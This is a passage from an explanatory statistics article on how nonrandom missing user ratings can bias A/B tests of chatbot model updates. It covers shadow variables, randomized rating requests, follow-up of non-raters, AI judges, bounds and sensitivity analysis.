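In recommendation systems, too, users' opinions can affect which items they rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service, in which 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The users then rated ten songs chosen at random, and gave far fewer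 four- and five-star ratings than they had given to songs they chose themselves.

Part of this difference may have come from what the service played, since users could steer it toward music they liked. Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference alone does not prove the ratings were missing not at random. However, they predicted the ratings of random songs better with a model that let opinions affect whether users rated a song than with one that assumed the ratings were missing at random. Held-out ratings that users had volunteered could not have tested the models fairly.

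### When the bias cancels between arms

As with an omitted covariate, the biases in the two arms can cancel. Here this depends on the ratio of the two response rates, $\kappa=r_0/r_1$. Among raters, the odds of being satisfied are

$$\frac{q\,r_1}{(1-q)\,r_0}=\frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which are the true odds divided by $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is the same in both arms, it cancels when the analyst divides one arm's odds by the other's, and the odds ratio among raters equals the true odds ratio. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, give the general condition. For people with the same covariates, the response probability must be the product of one factor that depends on the arm and another that depends on the outcome. A more prominent rating button that doubled everyone's response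 rate would meet this condition.

Subtracting one arm's satisfaction rate from the other's does not cancel the bias exactly. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely to respond in both arms, raters would report 50% satisfaction with the old model and 43% with the update. The company would see a loss of 7 points instead of 5, but would still know that the update did harm. If the update had no effect, satisfaction among raters would be the same in both arms.

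In the example, $\kappa$ falls from 4 to 2. The true odds of satisfaction fall from 4 to 3, an odds ratio of 0.75, but the odds ratio among raters is 0.75 × 4/2 = 1.5. A much smaller change in who responds would have hidden the harm. If the update had raised the response rate of satisfied users only from 1% to 1.33%, the ratings would have shown no difference between the versions, and any larger increase would have made the update look better.

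A change in the assistant's tone could plausibly do this. If the updated model is warmer, satisfied users may leave a thumbs-up out of politeness, as some of Meta's users may have done when they gave hearts to goodbye messages. If it apologizes more gracefully, annoyed users may not bother to complain. Either reaction lowers $\kappa$ without making anyone more satisfied, even if the company leaves the rating buttons unchanged.

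The odds ratio can also be biased when responding depends on how satisfied people are, not just whether they are satisfied. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines this for outcomes measured on a scale and then split into two categories. The bias was very small when the outcome only weakly affected the chance of responding, but it grew as that effect became stronger and more data were missing. In the workspace experiment, an update might make mildly annoyed users furious without changing the number of dissatisfied users. If furious users complain more often, satisfaction will appear to fall among raters even though just as many users are satisfied as before.

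### Two explanations for the same ratings

The company cannot tell from its ratings whether it has this problem. The table gives two explanations for the experiment's results.

| | A: old model | A: update | B: old model | B: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, among all users | 80% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Response rate if satisfied | 1% | 2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Response rate if dissatisfied | 4% | 4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
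| Favorable ratings per 10,000 users | 80 | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| Unfavorable ratings per 10,000 users | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Under explanation A, the update lowers satisfaction by 5 points. Under explanation B, ratings are missing at random and the update raises satisfaction by 10 points. The expected data are the same under both explanations, no matter how many users the experiment includes.

Many other explanations also fit the data. In the old model's arm, the data determine only that $q\,r_1=0.008$ and $(1-q)\,r_0=0.008$. These are two equations with three unknowns, so any satisfaction rate from 0.8% to 99.2% is possible with suitable response rates. The effect could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 98 points to a gain of 98.

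Explanation B is an instance of a general result. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any fitted model in which data are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they imply about the missing values. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) explains that any test using only the observed data therefore rejects both models equally often, because both imply the same distribution of those data.

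Analysts sometimes test whether data are missing at random, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such tests depend on the alternative model being right, which the data cannot fully confirm. Assuming a standard form for the models may not guarantee identification either. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) note in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* that identification can fail even if the outcome is normally distributed and the response probability is a logistic function of the outcome.

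### Assumptions about how users respond

The company needs information from outside the ratings to choose between explanations. Morandi and Viswanathan tried supplying it through priors, probability distributions that describe what an analyst believes about unknown quantities before seeing the data.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated user feedback with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several AI responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or higher as satisfactory and grouped the prompts into 18 topics. They dropped about half of the original sample because it fit no topic, which left 10,232 responses, 62.5% of them satisfactory. Satisfied users left feedback with a probability between 2% and 12%, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave feedback, by a factor that also varied by topic. Morandi and Viswanathan changed the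 maximum factor between simulations. The table shows how far each estimate was from 62.5%, in percentage points.

| Method | Maximum factor 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Weighting by topic | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Satisfaction affects responding, weak priors | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Same model, informative priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

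The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the lower figure appears to be a typo for 2.5. In the paper's main setting, where the maximum factor is 10, all four models with weak priors were off by 22 to 33 points. With informative priors, the error was between 4 and 13 points at every setting. An AIPW estimator that used topic as its only covariate, with separate rates for each topic, would give the same result as weighting by topic, so it would be off by 25 points in the main setting.

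One of the models with weak priors assumed that satisfaction did not affect responding within a topic. Its estimate was off by 26 points, but it predicted the feedback almost as well as the model with informative priors. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore warn against choosing a correction by how well it predicts feedback.

The informative priors describe how users respond and don't directly concern satisfaction. One is centered on a response rate of around 7% for satisfied users, and the other on a $\kappa$ of around 2.5, with values between about 1.4 and 4.6 the most likely. These priors suited the simulation, where satisfied users' response rates also averaged about 7%. The error was smallest when the typical simulated value of $\kappa$ was 1.7 or 3.2, and larger when it was 1 or 5.5. If dissatisfied users had been no more likely to respond than satisfied users, weighting by topic would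 have served the company better than using these priors.

It is doubtful that a company could know these quantities. The abstract says that a company can read what it needs from its feedback data without knowing who was satisfied. But those data show the number of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and the response rates also depend on how many users are satisfied:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{thumbs-downs}}{\text{thumbs-ups}}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

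In the old model's arm, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs are equal, so $\kappa$ is 4 if 80% of users are satisfied and 1 if 50% are. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that the company has to guess $q$, and suggest 50% as a convenient value. They argue that this is not circular because their priors are wide enough to cover the error from any plausible guess, which they put between 30% and 70%. The true value in the example is 80%, which is outside that range. If a company guessed 50% and applied the resulting $\kappa$ to the same ratings, its estimate of the share of satisfied users would also be 50%.

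Wide priors also produce wide intervals. In 50 repetitions of the main simulation, every 95% interval contained the true value, but the median width was 40 points. An interval that wide might help a company that has no idea whether most of its users are satisfied, but the company could not use it to detect a loss of 5 points.

For comparing two versions, the most important assumption is that the priors carry over from one model to the next as long as the rating interface stays the same. Suppose the company knew that $\kappa$ was 4 under the old model and used that value for both arms. It would correctly estimate 80% satisfaction with the old model. For the update, it would multiply the raters' odds of 1.5 by 4 and estimate 86%. It would still report a gain of about 6 points, because the update changed $\kappa$.

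### Whether conversation logs can make ratings missing at random

A company could reply that it has much richer covariates than a medical trial, including what users wrote, how often they repeated a request and whether they gave up. Users with nearly identical conversations may be equally likely to respond whether or not they are satisfied. And if the company can tell clearly from its logs who is satisfied, satisfaction varies little among users with similar logs. The factor $q(1-q)$ in the covariance is then close to zero, because almost everyone, or almost no one, in each group is satisfied.

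The approach can still apply to these logs, even though they come from after the switch, because Yildiz and colleagues treat each arm as a separate missing-data problem and allow the covariates to depend on the arm. The analyst can therefore adjust for the kinds of conversation in each arm separately.

However, this works only if the logs are very informative. Suppose the company can sort the conversations in the earlier example into smooth and rough ones, and that in both arms 90% of satisfied users have smooth conversations and 85% of dissatisfied users have rough ones. Adjusting for conversation type gives estimates of 66.9% for the old model and 68.4% for the update. The false gain shrinks from 10 points to 1.5, but the true effect is a loss of 5 points.

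Real logs may well be less informative than that. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether language models could predict what users liked about personalized research reports. Four models were given the same papers and other context as the users, along with a few examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The test was deliberately hard because it paired disliked output with liked output in a similar style, and models built for the task might do better. Still, the result suggests that a record of what the user saw can leave a lot of doubt about whether they were satisfied.

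In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, a language model scored customers' satisfaction from their support transcripts on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores averaged 3.62 for customers who had left a rating and 2.91 for those who had not. Transcripts can therefore reveal differences between raters and other customers, and adjusting for those differences would change the result. Satisfied customers seem to have responded more often here, the opposite of what Morandi and Viswanathan's priors assume.

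But the scores of customers who left no rating could not be checked, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real and how much comes from the model scoring unrated conversations differently. The model also scored satisfaction at least two points too high in 39 conversations, and in 23 of those the assistant had been fluent and courteous but had left the customer's task partly undone. Such scoring could overstate the benefit of an update that made the assistant more polished but no more useful.

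Adjusting for many covariates can also fail to help. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) examines a 2022 survey that about a third of eligible US federal employees answered. Among respondents, 31% were not satisfied with their organization. Adjusting for agency, location, age, supervisory status and several other characteristics raised the figure to 34%. However, the dissatisfied share of each day's respondents fell from about 35% to 27% over the six weeks of the survey, as would happen if dissatisfied employees tended to answer early, leaving fewer of them to answer later. Auerbach's model of this decline suggests that only about 20% of all employees were dissatisfied and that they were about twice as likely to respond as other employees.

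If he is right, the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. His own figure is not conclusive, because it depends on the two groups' relative response rates not changing abruptly during the survey. He also invents an example in which adjustment makes the estimate worse. Half of all employees are dissatisfied, as are 47% of respondents, but adjusting for supervisory status lowers the estimate to 35%. This can happen when both satisfaction and engagement help people become supervisors. Adjusting for data from conversation logs carries a similar risk, because satisfaction affects how long users talk to the assistant and what they ask it.

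Morandi and Viswanathan suggest dividing conversations into finer topics and checking whether the estimate changes. If it does, the coarser topics were probably inadequate. An unchanged estimate is less informative, because the new topics may be unrelated to whatever makes dissatisfied users respond. A user's patience, for example, may not show up in any topic.

Better evidence would have to include the satisfaction of people who do not normally leave ratings. If they were as satisfied as those who volunteered ratings after similar conversations, the reply would be much more convincing. The company would need to make this comparison in both arms, since an update that changes the assistant's tone may also change which satisfied users leave ratings.

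## Extra data and assumptions that can recover the effect

In the last section's example, the ratings appear to show a gain of 10 points, although the update lowers satisfaction by 5. To find the true effect, the company needs either a variable that reveals how satisfaction affects whether people respond, or answers from people who did not rate.

### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to satisfaction but unrelated to who leaves a rating among equally satisfied users with the same covariates. Miao and colleagues give the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut that sought assessments from teachers. Some teachers did not respond, possibly because of what they would have reported, but every child had a report from a parent. Parents and teachers probably tend to agree, but among children whose teachers would give the same assessment, the parent's report is unlikely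 to affect whether the teacher responds.

Conversation logs might play the same role for the company. In the last section, adjusting for whether conversations were smooth or rough still left a false gain of 1.5 points, but the same data give the right answer if the company treats conversation type as a shadow variable instead of a covariate.

| | Old model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth conversations among satisfied raters, $a$ | 90% | 90% |
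| Smooth conversations among dissatisfied raters, $b$ | 15% | 15% |
| Smooth conversations among all users, $s$ | 75% | 71.25% |
| Implied satisfaction among all users, $q$ | 80% | 75% |

If conversation type does not affect who rates among equally satisfied users, then $a$ and $b$ also hold for users who left no rating. The overall share of smooth conversations must therefore be $s=qa+(1-q)b$, which gives

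$$q=\frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

For the old model, this is (0.75 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.80.

The two analyses use the same numbers but make different assumptions. Adjusting for conversation type assumes that, after similar conversations, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. The shadow-variable analysis assumes that equally satisfied users are equally likely to respond, whatever their conversations were like. Both fit the ratings perfectly here, so the company has to choose between them on other grounds.

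The shadow-variable estimate is also imprecise. With 10,000 users per arm, the standard error of the effect is about 4.7 points, so the company would need perhaps 100,000 users per arm to see clearly that the update did harm. It would need far more users if the shadow variable were only weakly related to satisfaction, because the formula divides by $a-b$, which would then be small.

Miao and colleagues show that a binary shadow variable is enough to identify the average of a binary outcome. It is not enough in general when the outcome has three values, so a company that collects five-star ratings would need a shadow variable with more values or further assumptions.

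### Which models must be correct

With many covariates, the company cannot solve a separate equation for every kind of user and has to fit models. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, use three:

- The odds ratio model describes how much satisfaction changes the odds of responding, for users with given covariates.
- The baseline response model gives the probability that a user responds if they are dissatisfied.
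- The baseline outcome model describes satisfaction and the shadow variable among people who respond.

The odds ratio model lets the analyst predict the satisfaction of nonrespondents. In the old model's arm, the odds of responding are 0.04/0.96 for dissatisfied users and 0.01/0.99 for satisfied ones, a ratio of 4.125. Half the respondents are satisfied, so their odds of being satisfied are 1. The odds are 4.125 times as high among nonrespondents, so 80.5% of them are satisfied.

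Let $\hat m_0(X)$ be this prediction for non-raters, and let $\hat\pi(X,Y)$ be the fitted response probability, which now depends on satisfaction. One of the estimators is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum\left\{\hat m_0(X)+\frac{R\,\big(Y-\hat m_0(X)\big)}{\hat\pi(X,Y)}\right\}.$$

The estimator looks like the AIPW formula, but its guarantee is weaker. The odds ratio model must be correct, because both the predictions and the weights depend on it. If it is, the estimator is consistent when either of the baseline models is correct. The ordinary AIPW estimator is the special case in which the analyst assumes the odds ratio is 1.

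Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen propose two other estimators with the same guarantee. One is a weighted average of the recorded answers, so its estimate of the share of satisfied users cannot exceed 100%. In their simulations, it had the smallest bias of the three when the weights varied widely and both baseline models were wrong. They also provide tests of the baseline models, but these can miss some errors and do not show that the shadow variable is valid.

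A chatbot company could easily get the odds ratio model wrong. If dissatisfied experts complain far more often than satisfied ones, while beginners stay silent either way, a model with a single ratio for all users would be wrong for both groups. The ratio can also differ between arms, as it does in the example.

The shadow variable itself is a more serious concern. When the assistant fails, users who readily show their feelings write angry messages and also press thumbs-down. Among equally dissatisfied users, those with visibly rough conversations would then be more likely to rate, which violates the assumption. An AI system's score of how satisfied a user sounds would have the same problem.

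### Evaluating a new model from old logs

A company may want to predict how users will respond to an update before releasing it. Off-policy evaluation uses logs from an old system to estimate how well a new one would do. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which response to give.

The simplest method reweights the old ratings. Suppose the old model answers 10% of ambiguous requests with a clarifying question, and the new one would for 50%. Each rating after a clarifying question counts five times, and each rating after an immediate answer counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. Two language models rarely write the same long response, so the company would have to group responses into types like these and assume that only the type affects satisfaction.

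Missing ratings add a second problem. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, study recommendation lists in which users are less likely to see the lower items. They reweight rewards for the new policy and also divide each recorded reward by its probability of being recorded. In their simulation with the strongest position effects, using rough estimates of those probabilities cut the mean squared error by 88% compared with ignoring the missing rewards. Despite the title, the chance of recording a reward in their model depends on the user's context and the item's position, not on the reward, so the method would not correct for dissatisfied users rating more often.

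*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows the outcome to affect what is missing. In its simulations, people with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. With 1,000 people followed for up to 10 steps, an estimator that ignored this was too low by 0.61, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. With 500 people they had contained it 90% of the time, so more data made the intervals less reliable. A weighted estimator reduced the bias to 0.02 and raised coverage to 94%, but it needed a valid shadow variable, which the simulation included.

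*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the next state, which the logs already contain, as the shadow variable. The next state is the situation that follows each action. The paper does not study chatbots, but its setup applies naturally to them. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's response, the reward is the user's satisfaction with that response, and the next state includes the user's next message. A user who moves on to a new task is probably more satisfied than one who repeats the request.

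The method learns a bridge function from the rated responses. This function gives each possible next state a score, chosen so that the average score equals the true reward. For example, suppose 90% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied users move on to a new task. The bridge function gives 1.133 for moving on and −0.2 for staying:

- Satisfied users average 0.9 × 1.133 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.
- Dissatisfied users average 0.15 × 1.133 − 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.

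The scores are hard to interpret for any one user, but their average over many users is the share who are satisfied. If 75% of all users move on, the average is 0.75 × 1.133 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. The analyst doesn't have to estimate response probabilities, so there are no extreme weights.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis. The hospital rewards were complete, so they deleted between 20% and 80% of them in a way that depended on the reward. The method's estimates stayed closer to the full-data result than those of the competing methods. But the hospital data favored the method, because the reward was the improvement in a severity score that was also part of the patient's state. The next state therefore nearly revealed the missing reward. A user's next message is much weaker evidence of their satisfaction.

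### Whether the next message is a valid shadow variable

The method assumes that, given the conversation, the response and the user's satisfaction, recording a rating is unrelated to what happens next. In a chatbot, pressing a rating button can violate this assumption. A thumbs-down might open a form where the user explains the problem, leaving them less reason to complain in the chat. A thumbs-down might also make the assistant try again.

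Even a small effect of this kind can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose that with the update, a thumbs-up makes the assistant offer more help with the same task, so 80% of satisfied raters move on to a new task, compared with 90% of other satisfied users. The company would learn the wrong bridge function from the raters, estimate that 86% of all users are satisfied with the update, and report a gain of 6 points when the true effect is a loss of 5.

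The company would struggle to detect this. Only 150 of the 10,000 users with the update press thumbs-up, so the share of all users who move on falls from 71.25% to 71.1%. An experiment that hid the buttons from a random group would need more than a million users per group to detect that difference reliably.

The product could instead record clicks silently and show any form after the conversation ends. This would remove the effect of the interface, but a user who has complained with a click may still feel less need to complain in words. Expressive users would still be more likely to click and to write revealing messages. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded influences on missingness can bias their estimates, and they leave a sensitivity analysis for future work. Without that analysis, next messages alone would be a poor basis for deciding on a launch.

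### Randomized rating requests

A response instrument affects who responds but is unrelated to the outcome, the reverse of a shadow variable. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, use the example of a household survey in Botswana where some people refused an HIV test. An experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take the test but cannot change whether they are infected.

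A company can create an instrument by randomizing how it asks for ratings. In each arm, half the users might see small buttons and the other half a question they must answer or dismiss. The two halves are equally satisfied on average, as long as the request does not annoy people.

The company can use this to test whether ratings are missing at random. If they are, raters should be equally satisfied under both kinds of request. A difference is evidence against the assumption, but finding no difference does not confirm it. For example, suppose the prominent question doubles everyone's response rate in the old model's arm, from 1% to 2% for satisfied users and from 4% to 8% for dissatisfied ones. Half the raters are satisfied under either request, so the test finds no difference. The company would see the same ratings if only 50% of users were satisfied and everyone's response rate rose from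 1.6% to 3.2%.

An instrument is therefore not enough to identify average satisfaction. Sun, Liu and colleagues show that when the outcome and the instrument each have two values, there are six unknown quantities but only five equations. They show that average satisfaction can be identified if we also assume that the instrument and the outcome do not interact in a logistic model of responding. This means that the prominent question multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor for satisfied and dissatisfied users.

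At the response rates typical of chatbots, this assumption helps very little, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small. If the prominent question doubles the odds, the response rates become 1.98% and 7.7%, and satisfaction among raters rises from 50% to 50.7%. The correction depends on that difference of 0.7 percentage points, which the company would need millions of users to measure. The assumption is useful only if the request raises response rates a great deal, as a payment might.

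Many changes to a request hardly affect who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examines a survey that randomized an advance postcard, the study's title, the placement of political questions and whether a prepaid reward was visible. Together, these features had no detectable effect on who responded (p = 0.418), so the paper does not use them as instruments.

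*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) applies the method to a 2019 survey of US adults and estimates support for Donald Trump in the Midwest to be 10 points higher than ordinary weighting does. Bailey cautions that either real nonresponse bias or an invalid instrument can produce such a gap. If the request mainly attracts supporters, the method may greatly overestimate how many supporters had not responded, and its estimate can be worse than one that assumes responses are missing at random.

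A cheerful prompt such as "Enjoying the assistant?" could cause this problem. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied and 5% of all users respond to the plain buttons. The cheerful prompt raises the response rate to 30% among satisfied users and 20% among dissatisfied ones. The instrument method would estimate satisfaction at 85%. An analyst who assumed ratings were missing at random under each kind of request would estimate 65%, much closer to the true 60%.

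Sun, Liu and colleagues also give a doubly robust estimator. It requires correct models of the instrument and of how satisfaction affects responding, plus either a correct baseline response model or a correct outcome model for respondents. Sun, Miao and Wickramarachchi (2023) point out in *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* that these last two models constrain each other, because together they must imply that the instrument is unrelated to the outcome. The analyst may therefore not have two independent chances to specify a model correctly.

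Their own estimator avoids this conflict, but it always needs a correct response model, along with either a correct model of the instrument or a correct outcome model for all users. A company that randomizes its requests already knows how it assigned the instrument, so its outcome model can be wrong. Its response model must still be correct, although this is the part the company knows least about.

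### Random follow-up of people who did not rate

The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025) raises the possibility of improving how respondents are recruited instead of looking for an instrument. One way to do this, called double sampling, is to take a random sample of the people who did not respond and try hard to get their answers.

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of double sampling for studies of weight-loss surgery that rely on health records. Many patients leave their health plan before the study can record their later weight, and those who leave may have done better or worse than those who stay. In earlier research, investigators had telephoned patients to get the missing weights.

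Suppose the company chooses 1,000 non-raters at random in each arm, and all of them answer. About 80.5% of those with the old model and 75.4% of those with the update say they are satisfied. Combining them with the raters gives

$$\text{old model: } 0.016\times0.50+0.984\times0.805=0.80,$$

$$\text{update: } 0.025\times0.60+0.975\times0.754=0.75.$$

The estimated effect is −5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8.6 to −1.4. These 2,000 answers are enough to show that the update did harm.

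The company does not need to assume anything about why people rated or stayed silent. Let $S$ be 1 for a non-rater whom the company follows up, $\eta(X)$ the probability of being chosen, and $\hat g(X)$ a prediction of satisfaction for non-raters. For one arm, the estimator is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum\left\{RY+(1-R)\left[\hat g(X)+\frac{S\,\big(Y-\hat g(X)\big)}{\eta(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The analyst uses raters' own answers. For everyone else, the analyst applies the AIPW formula, replacing the probability of volunteering a rating with the probability of being chosen for follow-up. The company set this probability. In the old model's arm, it is 1,000/9,840, or about 0.10.

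As with AIPW, the bias is an average of the error in the probabilities multiplied by the error in the predictions. If everyone answers, the error in the probabilities is zero by design, so the estimator is consistent even if the predictions are poor. Levis and colleagues also had to model who received which operation, because patients and doctors chose the operation. The company randomized the update, so it also knows each user's probability of receiving it.

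The probability of selection can vary between users. For example, the company might follow up 20% of experts and 5% of casual users, and use the corresponding weights. But every non-rater must have some chance of selection, including people who no longer open the app.

### An AI judge as the outcome model

The company could have an AI judge, a language model that reads a conversation and scores it, predict whether each user who left no rating was satisfied. These predictions can be wrong, but good ones make the estimate more precise.

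Relying on the judge alone is risky. Suppose it overrates the update because of its warmer tone, and predicts that 82% of non-raters are satisfied with the old model and 90% with the update, when the true figures are 80.5% and 75.4%. If the company accepts these predictions, it will report a gain of about 8 points.

The follow-up answers correct this. Among the non-raters who answer, the judge's predictions are too high by about 1.5 points for the old model and 14.6 points for the update. Subtracting these errors from the judge's averages brings the estimated effect back to −5 points. This works because the company chose these people at random, so the judge's average error for them is a fair estimate of its average error for all non-raters. Its average error for people who volunteered ratings would not be a fair estimate.

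Statisticians call this combination prediction-powered inference. It averages a model's predictions over a large dataset, then corrects that average using the model's average error on a smaller random sample with known answers. It is a special case of the formula above when every non-rater has the same chance of selection. If the company uses the follow-up answers to tune the judge, it also needs to use cross-fitting.

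The judge reduces variance more when it predicts the follow-up answers better. The language-model scores in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* correlated at about 0.65 with customers' own ratings. If a judge did equally well for non-raters, and the analyst rescaled its scores to fit the follow-up answers, the follow-up part of the variance would fall by about 42%. Collecting about 70% more follow-up answers would have the same effect. The judge is therefore useful when each answer requires several phone calls, but it cannot replace the answers.

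### When follow-up fails

Follow-up also relies on people giving the same answer they would have given the first time. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues call this outcome stability in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017). It can fail if people answer differently on the phone than on a screen. For example, a user might be more polite about the assistant to a caller than to an app. It can also fail if a payment makes people answer more generously, or if the effect changes before the follow-up. The company can reduce these problems by repeating the question in the same words soon after the first request.

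The other danger is that some people won't answer the follow-up. The company knows the probability of choosing someone but not the probability that they will reply. Suppose that with the old model, 70% of the chosen non-raters answer, whether or not they are satisfied. With the update, 75% of the satisfied ones and 55% of the dissatisfied ones answer, or about 70% overall. If the company treats those who answer as representative, it will estimate satisfaction at 80% in both arms and miss the harm.

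Levis and colleagues note that some kinds of follow-up, such as reading a patient's chart, don't require the person's cooperation. Similarly, a company can have experts check a random sample of conversations to learn whether the assistant's answers were correct. But satisfaction is the user's own judgment, so the company has to ask users about it.

### Worst-case bounds

If some people never answer, the company can still calculate the range of possible effects. It finds the two ends of the range by assuming that all of these people are satisfied in one arm and dissatisfied in the other, and then the reverse. Coppock and colleagues combine these bounds with double sampling, so the assumptions apply only to people who did not answer the follow-up.

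The table shows the bounds for the example, ignoring chance error. In the middle row, 70% of the chosen non-raters answer, and satisfaction does not affect which of them do.

| Follow-up | Satisfaction, old model | Satisfaction, update | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 99.2% | 1.5% to 99.0% | −98 to +98 points |
| 70% answer | 56% to 86% | 53% to 82% | −33 to +26 points |
| Everyone answers | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

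For an outcome between 0 and 1, the width of the interval for the effect is the sum of the shares still missing in the two arms. Without follow-up, the width is 0.984 + 0.975 = 1.96. If 70% of the people chosen for follow-up answer, the other 30% represent everyone who would not have answered, so the width falls to 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.59. The interval still includes both a large loss and a large gain. It could rule out a benefit only if more than 95% of the people chosen answered.

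The width of the interval depends on the response rate to the follow-up, not on how many people the company contacts. The company would do better to keep contacting 300 non-raters in each arm until nearly all of them answer than to email all 10,000 users once. With 300 per arm, the standard error of the effect is about 3.3 points, which is small compared with an interval 59 points wide.

### Sensitivity analysis

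Worst-case bounds include implausible possibilities, such as all silent users being dissatisfied in one arm and satisfied in the other. A sensitivity analysis measures how much silent users would have to differ from those who responded before the conclusion changed.

Wang and colleagues, whose estimator for cluster trials appeared earlier, provide a version for those trials. Let $\gamma_a$ be the average outcome of respondents minus that of non-respondents with the same covariates in arm $a$, and let $h_a$ be the share of outcomes missing. If $\gamma_a$ is the same for all kinds of people in an arm, and at least one of the two models is correct, the bias of the estimated effect approaches

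$$h_1\gamma_1-h_0\gamma_0.$$

The full formula has another term for cluster members who never joined the study. The company can leave out this term if it has records for everyone in each workspace.

The data show $h_1$ and $h_0$, but the analyst has to try a range of values for $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_0$, which the data do not show. Wang and colleagues look for the tipping point, the smallest departure from missing at random that would make a statistically significant result no longer significant. In their simulations, results were less sensitive when there were more clusters or fewer missing outcomes. But more clusters help only by narrowing the confidence interval, so they cannot move the tipping point beyond the value that would cancel the estimate.

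In the example, 97.5% of answers are missing with the update and 98.4% with the old model. Raters are less satisfied than other users, and because almost all answers are missing, the estimated gain of 10 points disappears if this gap is about 10 points smaller with the update than with the old model. The actual gap is 15 points with the update and 30 with the old model, so the true effect is negative.

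The estimate from the workplace trial that Wang and colleagues analyzed was much less fragile, because only 20% of the ratings were missing. If a similar share was missing in both arms, the gap in average ratings between respondents and non-respondents would have to differ between the arms by a full point on the 1-to-5 scale to cancel the estimated effect of 0.20. Wang and colleagues found the results relatively robust.

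Follow-up also makes the company's result more robust. If 70% of the chosen non-raters answer and the estimate is −5 points, the people still missing represent about 29% of users. To cancel the estimated loss, the gap between them and the people who answered the follow-up would have to differ between the arms by about 17 points. The company could judge whether that is plausible by following up further with some of the remaining people, or by comparing the gaps between easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach users in earlier experiments.

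## How users affect one another and what this does to the estimate

Even if every user answered the follow-up survey, the company could misjudge the update, because an experiment can change the experience of users who never receive the new model. Users can affect one another in at least five ways, and Prague and colleagues' result covers only some of them.

| Route | Example | Does the cluster-trial result cover it? |
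|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' baseline characteristics | Before the experiment, an expert filled the workspace with good instructions | Yes, under the rule for shared covariates given earlier |
| Colleagues' assigned model | A colleague's updated assistant drafts a report that the user works from | Yes, if the whole workspace has the same model |
| Colleagues' prompts after the switch | The update leads colleagues to save better prompts for everyone | Yes, unless the prompts also affect who responds |
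| Shared memory or training data | The old model learns from conversations with the updated one | No |
| Colleagues' ratings | A user sees a colleague's complaint and adds their own | Only if the colleague's opinion makes no difference |

Colleagues' assigned model causes no trouble here because the company randomizes whole workspaces.

### Prompts written after the switch

An analyst can adjust for colleagues' job roles and past usage, but can't treat the prompts colleagues write after the switch in the same way, because those prompts are partly a result of the update. For example, the updated assistant might differ from the old model only in suggesting improvements to the prompts that colleagues save for one another.

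| | Old model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Users with good shared prompts | 40% | 60% |
| Satisfied, if the prompts are good | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied, if the prompts are poor | 50% | 50% |
| Satisfied, among all users | 62% | 68% |

The update raises satisfaction by 6 points, entirely through the prompts. If the analyst enters prompt quality as a baseline covariate, the AIPW estimator predicts each user's satisfaction under both versions while holding their prompts fixed. Across the two arms, half the users have good prompts, so the average prediction is 65% for either version. The adjustment removes the effect the company wanted to measure, and the estimate is zero.

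Comparing users with the same prompts can also mislead in the other direction. If the update helps weaker teams write good prompts, then among workspaces with good prompts, the update arm will have more weak teams than the other arm. Any difference in satisfaction between the arms will then partly reflect this difference in teams.

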